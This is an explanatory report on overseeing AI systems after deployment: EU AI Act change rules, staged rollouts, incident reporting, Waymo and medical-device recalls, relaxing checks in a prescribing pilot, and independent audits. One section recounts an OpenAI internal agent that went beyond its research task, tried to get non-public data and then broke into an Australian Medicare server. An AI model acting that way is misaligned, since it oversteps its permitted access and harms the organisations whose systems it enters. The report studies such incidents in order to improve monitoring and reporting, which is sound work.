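Ferrario argued in May 2026 that the Act has an implicit test for whether a changed system is still the same one. Under this test, the first assessment fixes the system's purpose and requirements, monitoring checks them, and a substantial modification creates a new system. Ferrario thinks the Act lacks a test for whether two systems in use at the same time count as one.

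In one of Ferrario's cases, a supplier that has sold licences to twelve institutions retrains a hospital triage system overnight for about a month after a disease outbreak. The supplier also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make further changes without the supplier's oversight. Accuracy stays stable and the supplier insists nothing essential has changed, but clinicians find the explanations have become useless.

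Under Ferrario's proposed test, a system stays the same over time if it keeps its function, the requirements that make it trustworthy, and the level at which it meets them. Two systems are the same at one moment if they match on all three. The new constraints and explanations change the requirements, so the hospital now has a different system unless the supplier planned the changes in advance.

The Act would probably give the same answer, since the changes affect transparency and nobody planned them. If the hospital's engineers made the substantial modification, Article 25 would make the hospital the new provider, and the original supplier would have to share documentation and known limitations. Ferrario's test therefore adds little on change over time in this case. The two differ when performance falls without any change to the software, for example because the patients have changed. Ferrario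 would then treat the system as having lost its identity, but the Act would not count this as a substantial modification, because that requires a change to the system itself. The provider would still have to correct the problem.

Ferrario's test also has difficulties. Under a strict reading, an improved system counts as a new one because its level has changed. Ferrario reduces this problem by grouping scores into broad bands, so that small changes don't count, but someone has to set the boundaries. A provider that chose very wide bands could keep almost any update within them.

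Ferrario is more convincing about systems that exist at the same time. If a fault appears at one of the twelve institutions, the other eleven need to know whether it affects them too, and the Act has no general test for this. The July 2026 amendment makes the gap more important, because its exemption covers further units of the same "type and model" without defining either word. The phrase is easy to apply to identical copies of a boxed product, but less clear for a service that runs on the provider's own computers with different settings for every customer. Until there is an official test, a supplier should record each customer's version, settings and local changes, and not assume that evidence from one site applies to another where these differ.

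### Three updates to the triage model

Suppose the triage model is for adults only and uses a rented language model to turn nurses' notes into a list of symptoms. It has been assessed in both the US and the EU, and the EU's high-risk rules apply. The supplier now wants to make three changes.

| Update | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on recent adult patients | No new application if the PCCP lists it and the model passes the agreed tests | No new assessment if the first one covered it; otherwise, it depends on whether compliance is affected |
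| Extend the model to children | New application in nearly all cases | New assessment, unless the first one already covered the extension |
| Replace the language model | Probably a new application | Probably a new assessment |

Retraining is the easiest update to plan, because the supplier knows roughly what data it will have and can set the pass marks beforehand. The same written protocol could form the basis of the plan in both places.

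Whether a model needs fresh approval for a new patient group depends on the wording of its original approval. If the model was approved for adults, that includes patients over eighty, so a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could cover retraining on more of their data and adding a specific claim about how well the model works for them. Children are outside the approved population, and their normal heart and breathing rates differ from those of adults. In the EU, a system's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specified, so extending the model to children would change its intended purpose.

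Replacing the language model is the hardest change to plan. A PCCP may include changes to a model's architecture, but the supplier has to justify them and explain how it manages the training and test data. It could hardly do so for another company's model that does not exist yet. There is also little precedent. The Congressional Research Service found in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI. In the EU, recital 128 of the Act cites a change of software architecture as one that may affect compliance. Ferrario considers it practically impossible to foresee every permissible change, especially with generative AI.

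The supplier could instead plan for any replacement that passes a fixed set of tests. This would cover more future models, but the tests would have to catch faults that the current model does not have. An assessor might also reasonably refuse such an open-ended plan.

The company that rents out the language model may also withdraw the old version before the new one is approved. The amended Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the supplier needs to comply, and the European Union has made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The agreement should specify a minimum notice period for changes and how long the old version will remain available.

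### Releasing an update in stages

Even an update that needs no new approval can fail in use, so many teams introduce it gradually. They first run it alongside the old version without showing users its output, then release it to a small share of users. They keep the old version ready in case they have to go back.

Running unseen, often called shadow mode, shows how both versions handle the same cases without exposing anyone to the new one's mistakes. Suppose Hospital A runs both versions of the triage model until it has 400 confirmed ill patients. The old version flags 320 of them and the new one 316, a difference of one percentage point. Only the old version flags 24 of the patients, and only the new one flags 20. Allowing for chance, with a one-sided 95% limit, the new version's sensitivity could be up to 3.7 points lower:

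1% + 1.645 × √(24 + 20 − 4² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 ≈ 3.7%

This is within the five-point margin in the supplier's plan. If the hospital had tested the versions on two separate groups of 400 ill patients and found the same two rates, the limit would have been about 5.7 points, and the new version would have failed. Testing both versions on the same patients removes much of the random variation between groups.

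Shadow mode, in which the new version runs but nobody sees its output, can still favour the old version. Nurses see only the old version's alerts, so doctors may examine the patients it flags more closely and find more of their infections. Shadow mode also can't show how people would respond to the new version.

A small release can show, for example, whether nurses override more alerts or take longer to deal with them. But it is a slow way to measure accuracy. If Hospital A receives 100 patients a day, of whom ten are ill, and uses the new version for 5% of all patients, the new version will be used on one ill patient every two days on average. Reaching 250 ill patients would take 500 days. A supplier with ten hospitals would do better to start with one whole hospital, which also spares nurses from receiving alerts from two versions at the same desk.

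Large consumer services have plenty of users to test an update on, but they can still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI did this when it tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small share of its users.

If an update needs fresh approval, the supplier needs that approval even to release it to only 5% of patients, though it may be able to run a formal trial. The European Union's July amendment extended the Act's rules on testing in real conditions to more products, including medical devices, subject to safeguards. Shadow mode is therefore often the better way to collect evidence before applying for approval, as long as the hospital has permission to use the patients' data.

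The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria and a plan for rollback, which means returning to the previous version. The team should decide in advance which result will trigger a rollback, who can order it and how long it may take, and should practise the rollback before release. If the software depends on a vendor's model, rollback may be impossible once the old model is no longer available. If a faulty update has already reached patients, the correction may also count as a device recall.

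After a rollback, the team can check whether the problem disappears. If the share of patients with alerts jumped from 17% to 25% on the day of the update and returned to 17% on the day of the rollback, the update was very likely the cause. A smaller change is harder to interpret, because a team usually rolls back an update after an unusually bad week, and the next week would probably have been better even without the rollback. The team should also find the patients the new version assessed, run their data through the old version and tell their doctors about any difference that could affect treatment.

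## Reporting incidents, correcting systems and changing how closely they are checked

Rolling back a faulty version stops it from reaching more patients, but the supplier still has to keep the evidence, tell the authorities where the law requires it, find the cause and show that its correction works. The supplier may have to report the incident before anyone knows the cause, and a hasty correction can destroy the evidence needed to find it.

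### Containing the failure and keeping the evidence

Suppose an alarm at Hospital A turns out to be real. Since the hospital bought new bedside monitors, the triage model has flagged only 65% of ill patients, below the 75% the supplier promised. The hospital can stop using the model for all patients or only for those on the new monitors.

The right choice depends on how well the nurses would do without the model. If nurses with the faulty model still notice 85% of ill patients and nurses alone would notice 80%, switching it off would do harm. If nurses have come to trust the model so much that they notice only 70% with it, the hospital should switch it off at once. The hospital can make this comparison quickly only if it measured the nurses' unaided performance before it installed the model.

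Before anyone changes the software, the provider should copy the model, its settings and the logs, and suspend any automatic deletion. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires part of this. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This need not delay containment, because Article 73 also allows a short, incomplete first report. Since July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has also been able to order companies to keep data and documents for some systems.

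The supplier can't copy a language model that it rents, but it can save the exact inputs, replies, times and version names, and ask the vendor to keep the old version available until the investigation ends.

### Who has to hear about it, and how soon

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California and New York have laws about "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. California's list covers deaths and injuries from stolen models or loss of control, harm from catastrophic risks, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls.

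| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | A death | Authority of the country where it happened | 10 days |
| | | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries | Same | 2 days |
| | | Other serious incidents | Same | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 75(1a) | Provider of a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises | Any serious incident | AI Office | Same as Article 73 |
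| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| | | The same, with imminent danger of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incident | New York State | 72 hours |

California's rules have applied since January 2026, and New York's start on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act* that New York had opened registration for developers and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Article 73 takes practical effect with the EU's other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028. Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

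The July 2026 amendment made the AI Office a recipient of reports on high-risk systems. The Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The exceptions include AI in products covered by Annex I, AI in critical infrastructure, and systems that police forces provide. The company behind the hiring tool rents its model from another firm, so it would report an incident in a German shop to the German authority. If the firm that made the model sold its own hiring tool, it would report to the AI Office.

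The AI Office must then promptly inform the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. That country may not be where the harm occurred. If an Irish company's tool discriminated against applicants in Germany, the amendment would require the AI Office to inform the Irish authority, and German officials might have to rely on general cooperation between authorities.

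The EU deadlines are maximums. In most cases, a provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The 15 days can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the retail chain learned of a serious incident on 1 March and told the software company on the 12th, the company could have only four days left to report it. Their contract should therefore require the chain to tell the company about incidents within a day or two.

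It is harder to say when discrimination occurred than when a death did. The hiring tool might reject qualified women slightly too often for months before the monthly figures show it clearly. The company should record when the alarm went off, when someone confirmed the problem and when it concluded that the law might have been broken. Otherwise, an authority could argue that the company was aware of the problem from the first bad month.

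Most failures of the triage model would be reported under different rules, because for medical devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries and deaths fall under the EU's medical device rules, which have their own deadlines. A supplier should work out in advance which reports go to which authority.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

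The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare site and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

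OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email was sent. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that officials were furious about the delay.

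A 15-day reporting limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August. Neither would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found the breach. OpenAI could find it only because it had kept the logs, but live monitoring might have stopped the agent after its failed attempt on the first agency, before it tried the second.

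The laws in the table probably would not have required a report anyway. The agent was not a high-risk system on the EU market, nobody was hurt, and the California and New York laws require companies to report to the state, not to a foreign government whose server a model has entered. Australia's government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. To cover this case, a law would need to apply to internal agents and require companies to notify the organisation they have harmed.

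The email's route and wording also matter. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", which was accurate but didn't make clear that an AI agent had already used the flaw. A company that finds such an incident should contact a named person, state in the first line what its system did, and phone if nobody replies within a few hours.

### Finding the cause and choosing a correction

An investigator can rerun the preserved cases while changing one thing at a time. If the triage model flags the missed patients after the investigator converts the new monitors' readings into the old format, the fault lies in the input. If the model still misses them, the investigator can try the previous version of the model and then the previous alert setting. If the logs show that the model did flag them, the investigator needs to find out what the nurses saw and did.

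The causes of some incidents remain unknown for a long time. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 US recalls of AI devices. Manufacturers attributed 42% of these recalls to software design and were still investigating the causes of 23%. For other devices that had come to market by the same route, 9% of recalls were still under investigation. AI faults may be harder to explain, or the AI recalls may be more recent.

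Only two of the 162 recalls were attributed to user error. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked at problem reports and safety notices instead, and found that problems with how people used the devices were the most common type, recorded for 12 of 43 recalled devices. Both findings can be right. If a confusing screen leads nurses to dismiss alerts, a report may describe a problem with use while the manufacturer later records a design fault. If the investigation goes no further than the nurse's mistake, the screen will probably not be fixed.

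The correction may be new software, better training, a narrower claim or withdrawal. New software may need fresh approval unless a predetermined change control plan covers it. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, the AI Act will require a provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that does not comply, and to inform the deployers.

After correcting a system, the supplier should rerun the cases that failed and add new cases that nobody used while developing the correction, because a patch can fix the known examples without fixing the general problem. The supplier should also rerun the old tests in case the patch has made something else worse.

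### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had to correct the same kind of fault twice. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides because its cars had entered construction zones. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen such incidents, and it resumed freeway rides later in the year.

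The problem then returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two cases behind the order. Three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and a day later a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Waymo soon stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country.

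On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no permanent remedy yet, so the cars stay off freeways. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, 13 days before it filed, so a software recall can record a correction that is already complete.

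The US road-safety regulator is also investigating whether an earlier update stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the recorded violations happened after the update, but that alone doesn't prove that it failed. Waymo said the update was complete on 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the regulator had almost a year of later driving to examine. A fair comparison would use violations per school bus encountered before and after the update. Still, any violation after the update shows that the correction was incomplete.

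Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and it reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. Both claims are compatible with the freeway ban. A low average crash rate is weak evidence of safety in construction zones, which make up a tiny part of all driving and where the people at risk are workers on foot.

To reopen the freeways, California wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A quiet fortnight would be weak proof. Eight incidents in 37 days is about 0.22 a day. If the next correction had no effect at all and Waymo drove as much as before, the chance of no incidents in 14 days would be:

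e^(−0.22 × 14) ≈ 5%

Two weeks without an incident would just about show that the rate had fallen, but not that it was now low. This assumes that incidents happen independently. Three cars entered the same closure on 5 November, which suggests that incidents cluster, so the wait should be longer. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, and it could collect evidence faster by sending those cars to construction zones.

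### Recalls of AI medical devices

Two studies of US recalls suggest how long a new medical device needs close attention. Most of the devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require a prospective trial on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list of cleared AI devices to its recall database in November 2024. Ren and colleagues followed devices authorised from 1995 to the end of August 2024.

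| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of 182 recall events came within a year of clearance | Half of the recalled devices had their recall within 458 days |
| Link with clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

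The 43% refers to recall events, not devices. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one device could contribute many events. About 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year, but the share of early recalls was roughly double the share earlier research found for 510(k) devices in general. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 events, and 108 events were still unresolved when the study ended.

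Both studies link missing clinical evidence to recalls, but the link is less certain than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, and the plausible range for their odds ratio was 1.6 to 4.7. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for more than thirty characteristics, the threefold difference in their raw figures shrank considerably. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely. Devices whose public documents lacked information about a study had a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the range of 0.84 to 3.52 is compatible with no difference.

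Neither study could show that validation prevents recalls, because careful manufacturers may both run trials and build better devices. But a clinical study can catch some faults before they affect patients, and the evidence gives no reason to skip one.

Under-reporting makes all these figures harder to interpret. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports of harm or malfunction for only 36 of 691 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 39% of those 36, but just 4% of the others. Faulty devices lead to more reports, and reports can prompt recalls. A device without reports may be safe, but it may also have few users, or users who don't recognise its errors. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching entry in either safety database the researchers searched.

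If manufacturers and hospitals missed half of all faults in every group of devices, recall rates would be half as high as they should be, but comparisons between groups would still hold. Uneven reporting is worse because it distorts those comparisons. Suppose 10% of devices have a serious fault, both among those that had a clinical study and among those that didn't. If people discover six in ten faults in one group and three in ten in the other, the recall rates will be 6% and 3%, and one group will look twice as dangerous although both are equally faulty. Uneven reporting may partly explain why Lee and colleagues found much higher odds of a recall for companies listed on a stock exchange. They suggest that investors press these companies to launch quickly, but larger companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to file recalls.

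Lee and colleagues left out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls, so the true number of corrections is probably higher. The reported times are also times to recall, and the first failure may have come months earlier. In Ren and colleagues' data, three-quarters of the recalled devices were recalled after more than 263 days. A hospital that watches a new device closely for only the first three months would miss most of the period in which serious problems come to light.

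### Relaxing checks as evidence builds up

Nobody can check every decision forever, so an oversight plan needs a rule for reducing checks over time. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments, without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) described three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

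Approval in advance can stop a bad prescription, while later review may find it only after the patient has used the cream. Reviewing only a sample will miss most errors but can show whether they are becoming more common. Later review is reasonable for acne creams because most mistakes cause a rash or do nothing. It would be much harder to justify for the triage model, since a patient with an untreated infection could die before anyone read the file.

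Suppose the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases. The software could still make some. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 100 cases this gives about 3%, and for 500 about 0.6%. If the software went on to treat 10,000 patients, those rates would mean 300 and 60 errors. Finding one or two errors raises the limits:

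| Errors found | Highest plausible rate after 100 cases | After 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 1.3% |

A pilot needs a limit on errors as well as a minimum number of patients, because the number of patients measures how much evidence there is but not whether it is good. If the state would tolerate an error rate of 1%, 100 patients without an error would be too few to show that the rate is that low. It would take 299 cases without an error, or 500 with at most one.

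The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error. A physician who has approved ninety sensible prescriptions in a row may not read the next one carefully. If the physician catches only 80% of errors, a clean record over 100 cases is consistent with a true error rate as high as 3.7%. The pilot could measure how many errors the physician catches by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue and removing them before they reach a pharmacy.

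Evidence from similar patients can look stronger than it is. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If only two of the first 100 patients are pregnant, the other 98 cases provide almost no evidence about whether the software handles pregnancy correctly. The physician could keep approving prescriptions for pregnant patients in advance until there have been enough cases to judge.

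Once the pilot reaches its final stage, the size of the weekly sample determines how quickly anyone would notice a decline. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week. If the error rate rose to 5%, the first week's sample would have a 64% chance of containing an error. If the error rate rose only to 1%, that chance would be 18%, and the physician would need about 15 weeks of checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

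California uses stages for self-driving cars too. Fredly (2026) reported in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that manufacturers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy, with 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles. By the same arithmetic, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would still be consistent with one every 17,000 miles or so, a much higher rate than that of human drivers. The test miles can reveal frequent faults, but evidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers has to come from later driving, which is one reason to keep checking after deployment.

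### When full checking should return

Factories have long used rules that work in both directions. Under ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of goods, an inspector switches to stricter checks when two out of five successive batches fail, and returns to normal when five in a row pass. An AI system needs more kinds of trigger, because a new model or a new group of patients can make old results irrelevant before any error appears. For the Utah pilot, sensible triggers might be:

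| Trigger | Example | What returns to full checking |
|---|---|---|
| One serious error | The software ignores a recorded allergy | All prescriptions, until someone finds the cause |
| Too many minor errors | Two or more in a weekly sample of 20 | All prescriptions |
| A changed system | The company replaces the underlying model | All prescriptions |
| A new use | The list of treatments grows to include tablets | Prescriptions for the new treatment |
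| An unexplained shift | The share of patients given the strongest cream doubles | Prescriptions for that cream |
| A returning fault | An error reappears after a correction | All prescriptions, for longer than before |
| A gap in the checks | Nobody reads the sample for two weeks | The unread cases, and new ones until the backlog is gone |

These triggers need to be in writing before the checks are relaxed, because afterwards the company will have customers who expect an instant prescription, and the physician may have other work. Whoever decides whether a trigger applies should not have a bonus that depends on the number of prescriptions.

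Some triggers will go off by chance. With a true error rate of 1%, a weekly sample of 20 would contain two or more errors in about one week in 60. The resulting week or two of extra work for a physician is acceptable. If a false trigger would close a whole service, the pilot could first double the sample and return to full checking only if the errors continued.

Near misses should count as well. A rule that paused any agent after a failed attempt at unauthorised access would have applied to OpenAI's agent before the Medicare breach.

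Full checking can be limited to part of what the system does. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets while specialists supervise them on freeways. This is sensible if the fault occurs only on freeways, but city streets have closed lanes too, so the company should look for the same fault there before assuming they are unaffected.

After a correction or a new model, the count of good cases should restart at zero. Nolla Health could shorten the wait by first running a new model on stored cases, but a physician should still approve its first real prescriptions.

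## Carrying out an independent audit

The company that sells the hiring tool monitors it, decides whether an update counts as planned and judges whether a correction worked. Even if the company is honest, it may miss things that an outsider would notice, and its customers can't easily check its work. An independent audit can help them, but its value depends on what the auditor could see, how long the work took and how much influence the company had over the report.

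### Who audits, and what they examine

In an internal audit, the company's own employees examine the system. They can read almost everything and question their colleagues, so they can find faults early, but outsiders have reason to doubt a favourable report. In a customer audit, the buyer examines its supplier, usually because the contract gives it the right to. The retail chain could check how the tool ranks applicants to its own shops, but it could not see other customers' data. It also may not want to discover that it has been rejecting people unfairly. A third-party auditor belongs to neither side, so its report carries more weight with the public if the auditor saw enough of the system.

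Auditors who are more independent of a company tend to have less access to its AI system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access that different auditors typically have. Internal teams can inspect the model and its training data. Outside auditors get documents and controlled tests, while independent researchers and users can only try inputs and look at the outputs.

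Audits also differ in what they examine:

| Object of the audit | Evidence for the hiring tool | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | Procedures, minutes, records of who approved the new model in June | Whether the company has sensible procedures and follows them | Whether the rankings are any good |
| Product | The auditor's own test CVs, run through the current version | How this version treats those CVs | How shop managers use the rankings |
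| Outcomes | Records of who applied, who got an interview and who got the job | Whether some groups did worse than others | Whether the tool was the cause |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system. The company could follow its procedure perfectly, rerun its fairness check after every model change and still miss a preference for AI-written CVs. A buyer who reads "independently audited" in a brochure should ask what the auditor examined.

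### Scope, criteria and access

The scope of an audit is the set of systems, sites and dates it covers. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose outside audits for developers of frontier models. They warn auditors not to treat one component as the whole organisation, and they want audits to include models that only staff can use. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare site was internal, so an audit of ChatGPT alone would have missed it. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, makes a similar point in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) about an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development.

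The auditor then needs agreed criteria to compare the evidence with, because two analyses of the same data can conflict if they define fairness differently. Vadlamani and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The software's developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

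Even a simple promise may need work before anyone can audit it. Suppose a chatbot company tells the public that "serious complaints are reviewed within 48 hours". The sentence doesn't specify which complaints are serious, when the 48 hours start, what counts as a review or who carries it out. The company and the auditor agree on the following criterion:

- A complaint is serious if it mentions a danger to someone's life or health, or a leak of personal data.
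- The time starts when the message reaches the company's server, and weekends count.
- A trained employee must read the complaint and record a decision. An automatic reply is not a review.
- The audit covers every complaint from the twelve months to September 2026.

The auditor also needs access to all the complaints. If the company hands over only those it marked as serious, the auditor won't find any serious ones it misclassified. The contract should list the data, systems and people the auditor may consult, and let the auditor publish any refusals. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that is about to examine OpenAI's safety tests, has the right to publish refusals. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to report what the lab asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected the lab's conclusions.

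### Evidence and testing

A manager's assurance that the team always meets the deadline is weak evidence. The complaints database is better, and the server's time stamps are better still if the complaints team can't edit them. Auditors usually combine several sources. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

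Suppose the chatbot company received 20,000 complaints in the year and marked 3,000 as serious. The auditor can't read them all, so she draws 60 of the 3,000 at random. She must draw them herself, because a company that chooses the sample can leave out the bad ones. If 2% of the reviews were late, the chance that her sample contains at least one late review is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁶⁰ = 1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

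About three audits in ten would therefore find nothing wrong. Rarer faults need much larger samples:

| Share of reviews that were late | Chance that 60 records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | Over 99% | 29 |

Even if none of the 60 sampled reviews were late, almost 5% of all reviews could plausibly have been late. The auditor should state that figure in the report, because "we found no late reviews" sounds like a stronger result than it is.

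In this case she finds three late reviews. All three complaints arrived on a Friday evening. She then reads 100 of the 17,000 complaints that the company did not mark as serious, and four of them describe a danger to someone's health. Each waited more than 48 hours. If both samples are typical, the totals for the year are:

| | Serious complaints | Late reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as serious | 3,000 | 150 (5%) |
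| Filed as ordinary | 680 (4% of 17,000) | 680 |
| Total | 3,680 | 830 (23%) |

The second sample changes the result from 5% late to 23%. The estimate is rough, since four in 100 could mean anything from about 190 to 1,700 misfiled complaints. The auditor should read a larger sample before she publishes a total. But she already knows that misfiling is probably a bigger problem than slow reviewing, which she could not have learned from the company's own list.

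The auditor can also test the complaints process by sending a few invented complaints on a Friday evening. One senior manager should know about them, so that they can stop staff from calling emergency services in response.

### Findings, publication and follow-up

A useful finding gives the criterion, the evidence, the cause and the correction, with a date. For the chatbot company it might read:

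> The company did not keep its 48-hour promise in the year to September 2026. Of 60 serious complaints, three waited longer because nobody was on duty from Friday evening to Monday morning. Staff also misfiled four of 100 other complaints. By 31 January the company should staff weekends and retrain the people who sort complaints.

The promise allows no exceptions, so one late review is enough to show that the company broke it. If the company had promised to review 95% of serious complaints on time, the first sample would not have shown whether it kept that promise. Three late reviews in 60 is exactly 5%, but the share of late reviews among all serious complaints could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

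Some audit findings don't fit a plain pass or fail, and a single overall grade can hide a disagreement between the auditor and the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

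The company should see a draft to correct factual errors, but it should not negotiate the conclusions. Readers can better judge whether it did if the auditor discloses what changed. After reviewing OpenAI's methods for testing its gpt-oss models, METR (2025) reported that it had removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request and had not changed its conclusions.

Follow-up means checking that the correction worked. The chatbot company's auditor should draw a new sample from complaints that arrived after the new weekend shifts began, including many from Friday evenings. Follow-up can also mean revising the audit. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. It promised another update if the final changes materially affected its opinion.

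### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit's findings warrant. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. Higher levels cost more and take longer because the auditor relies on fewer assumptions and has to check more.

| Level | Access | Duration | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly what the company provides about a particular system | A limited period | Low: the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements |
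| AAL-2 | More non-public information, about the company as a whole | Longer | Better: the auditor relies less on those statements |
| AAL-3 | Wider again, so that auditors can check more claims directly | Longer again | High, but a determined company might still deceive the auditor |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test every important assumption | Continuous | The auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter |

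They recommend that all frontier developers meet AAL-1 now, and that those with the most advanced models aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the proposal calls for companies and governments to fund research and trials that could make them feasible.

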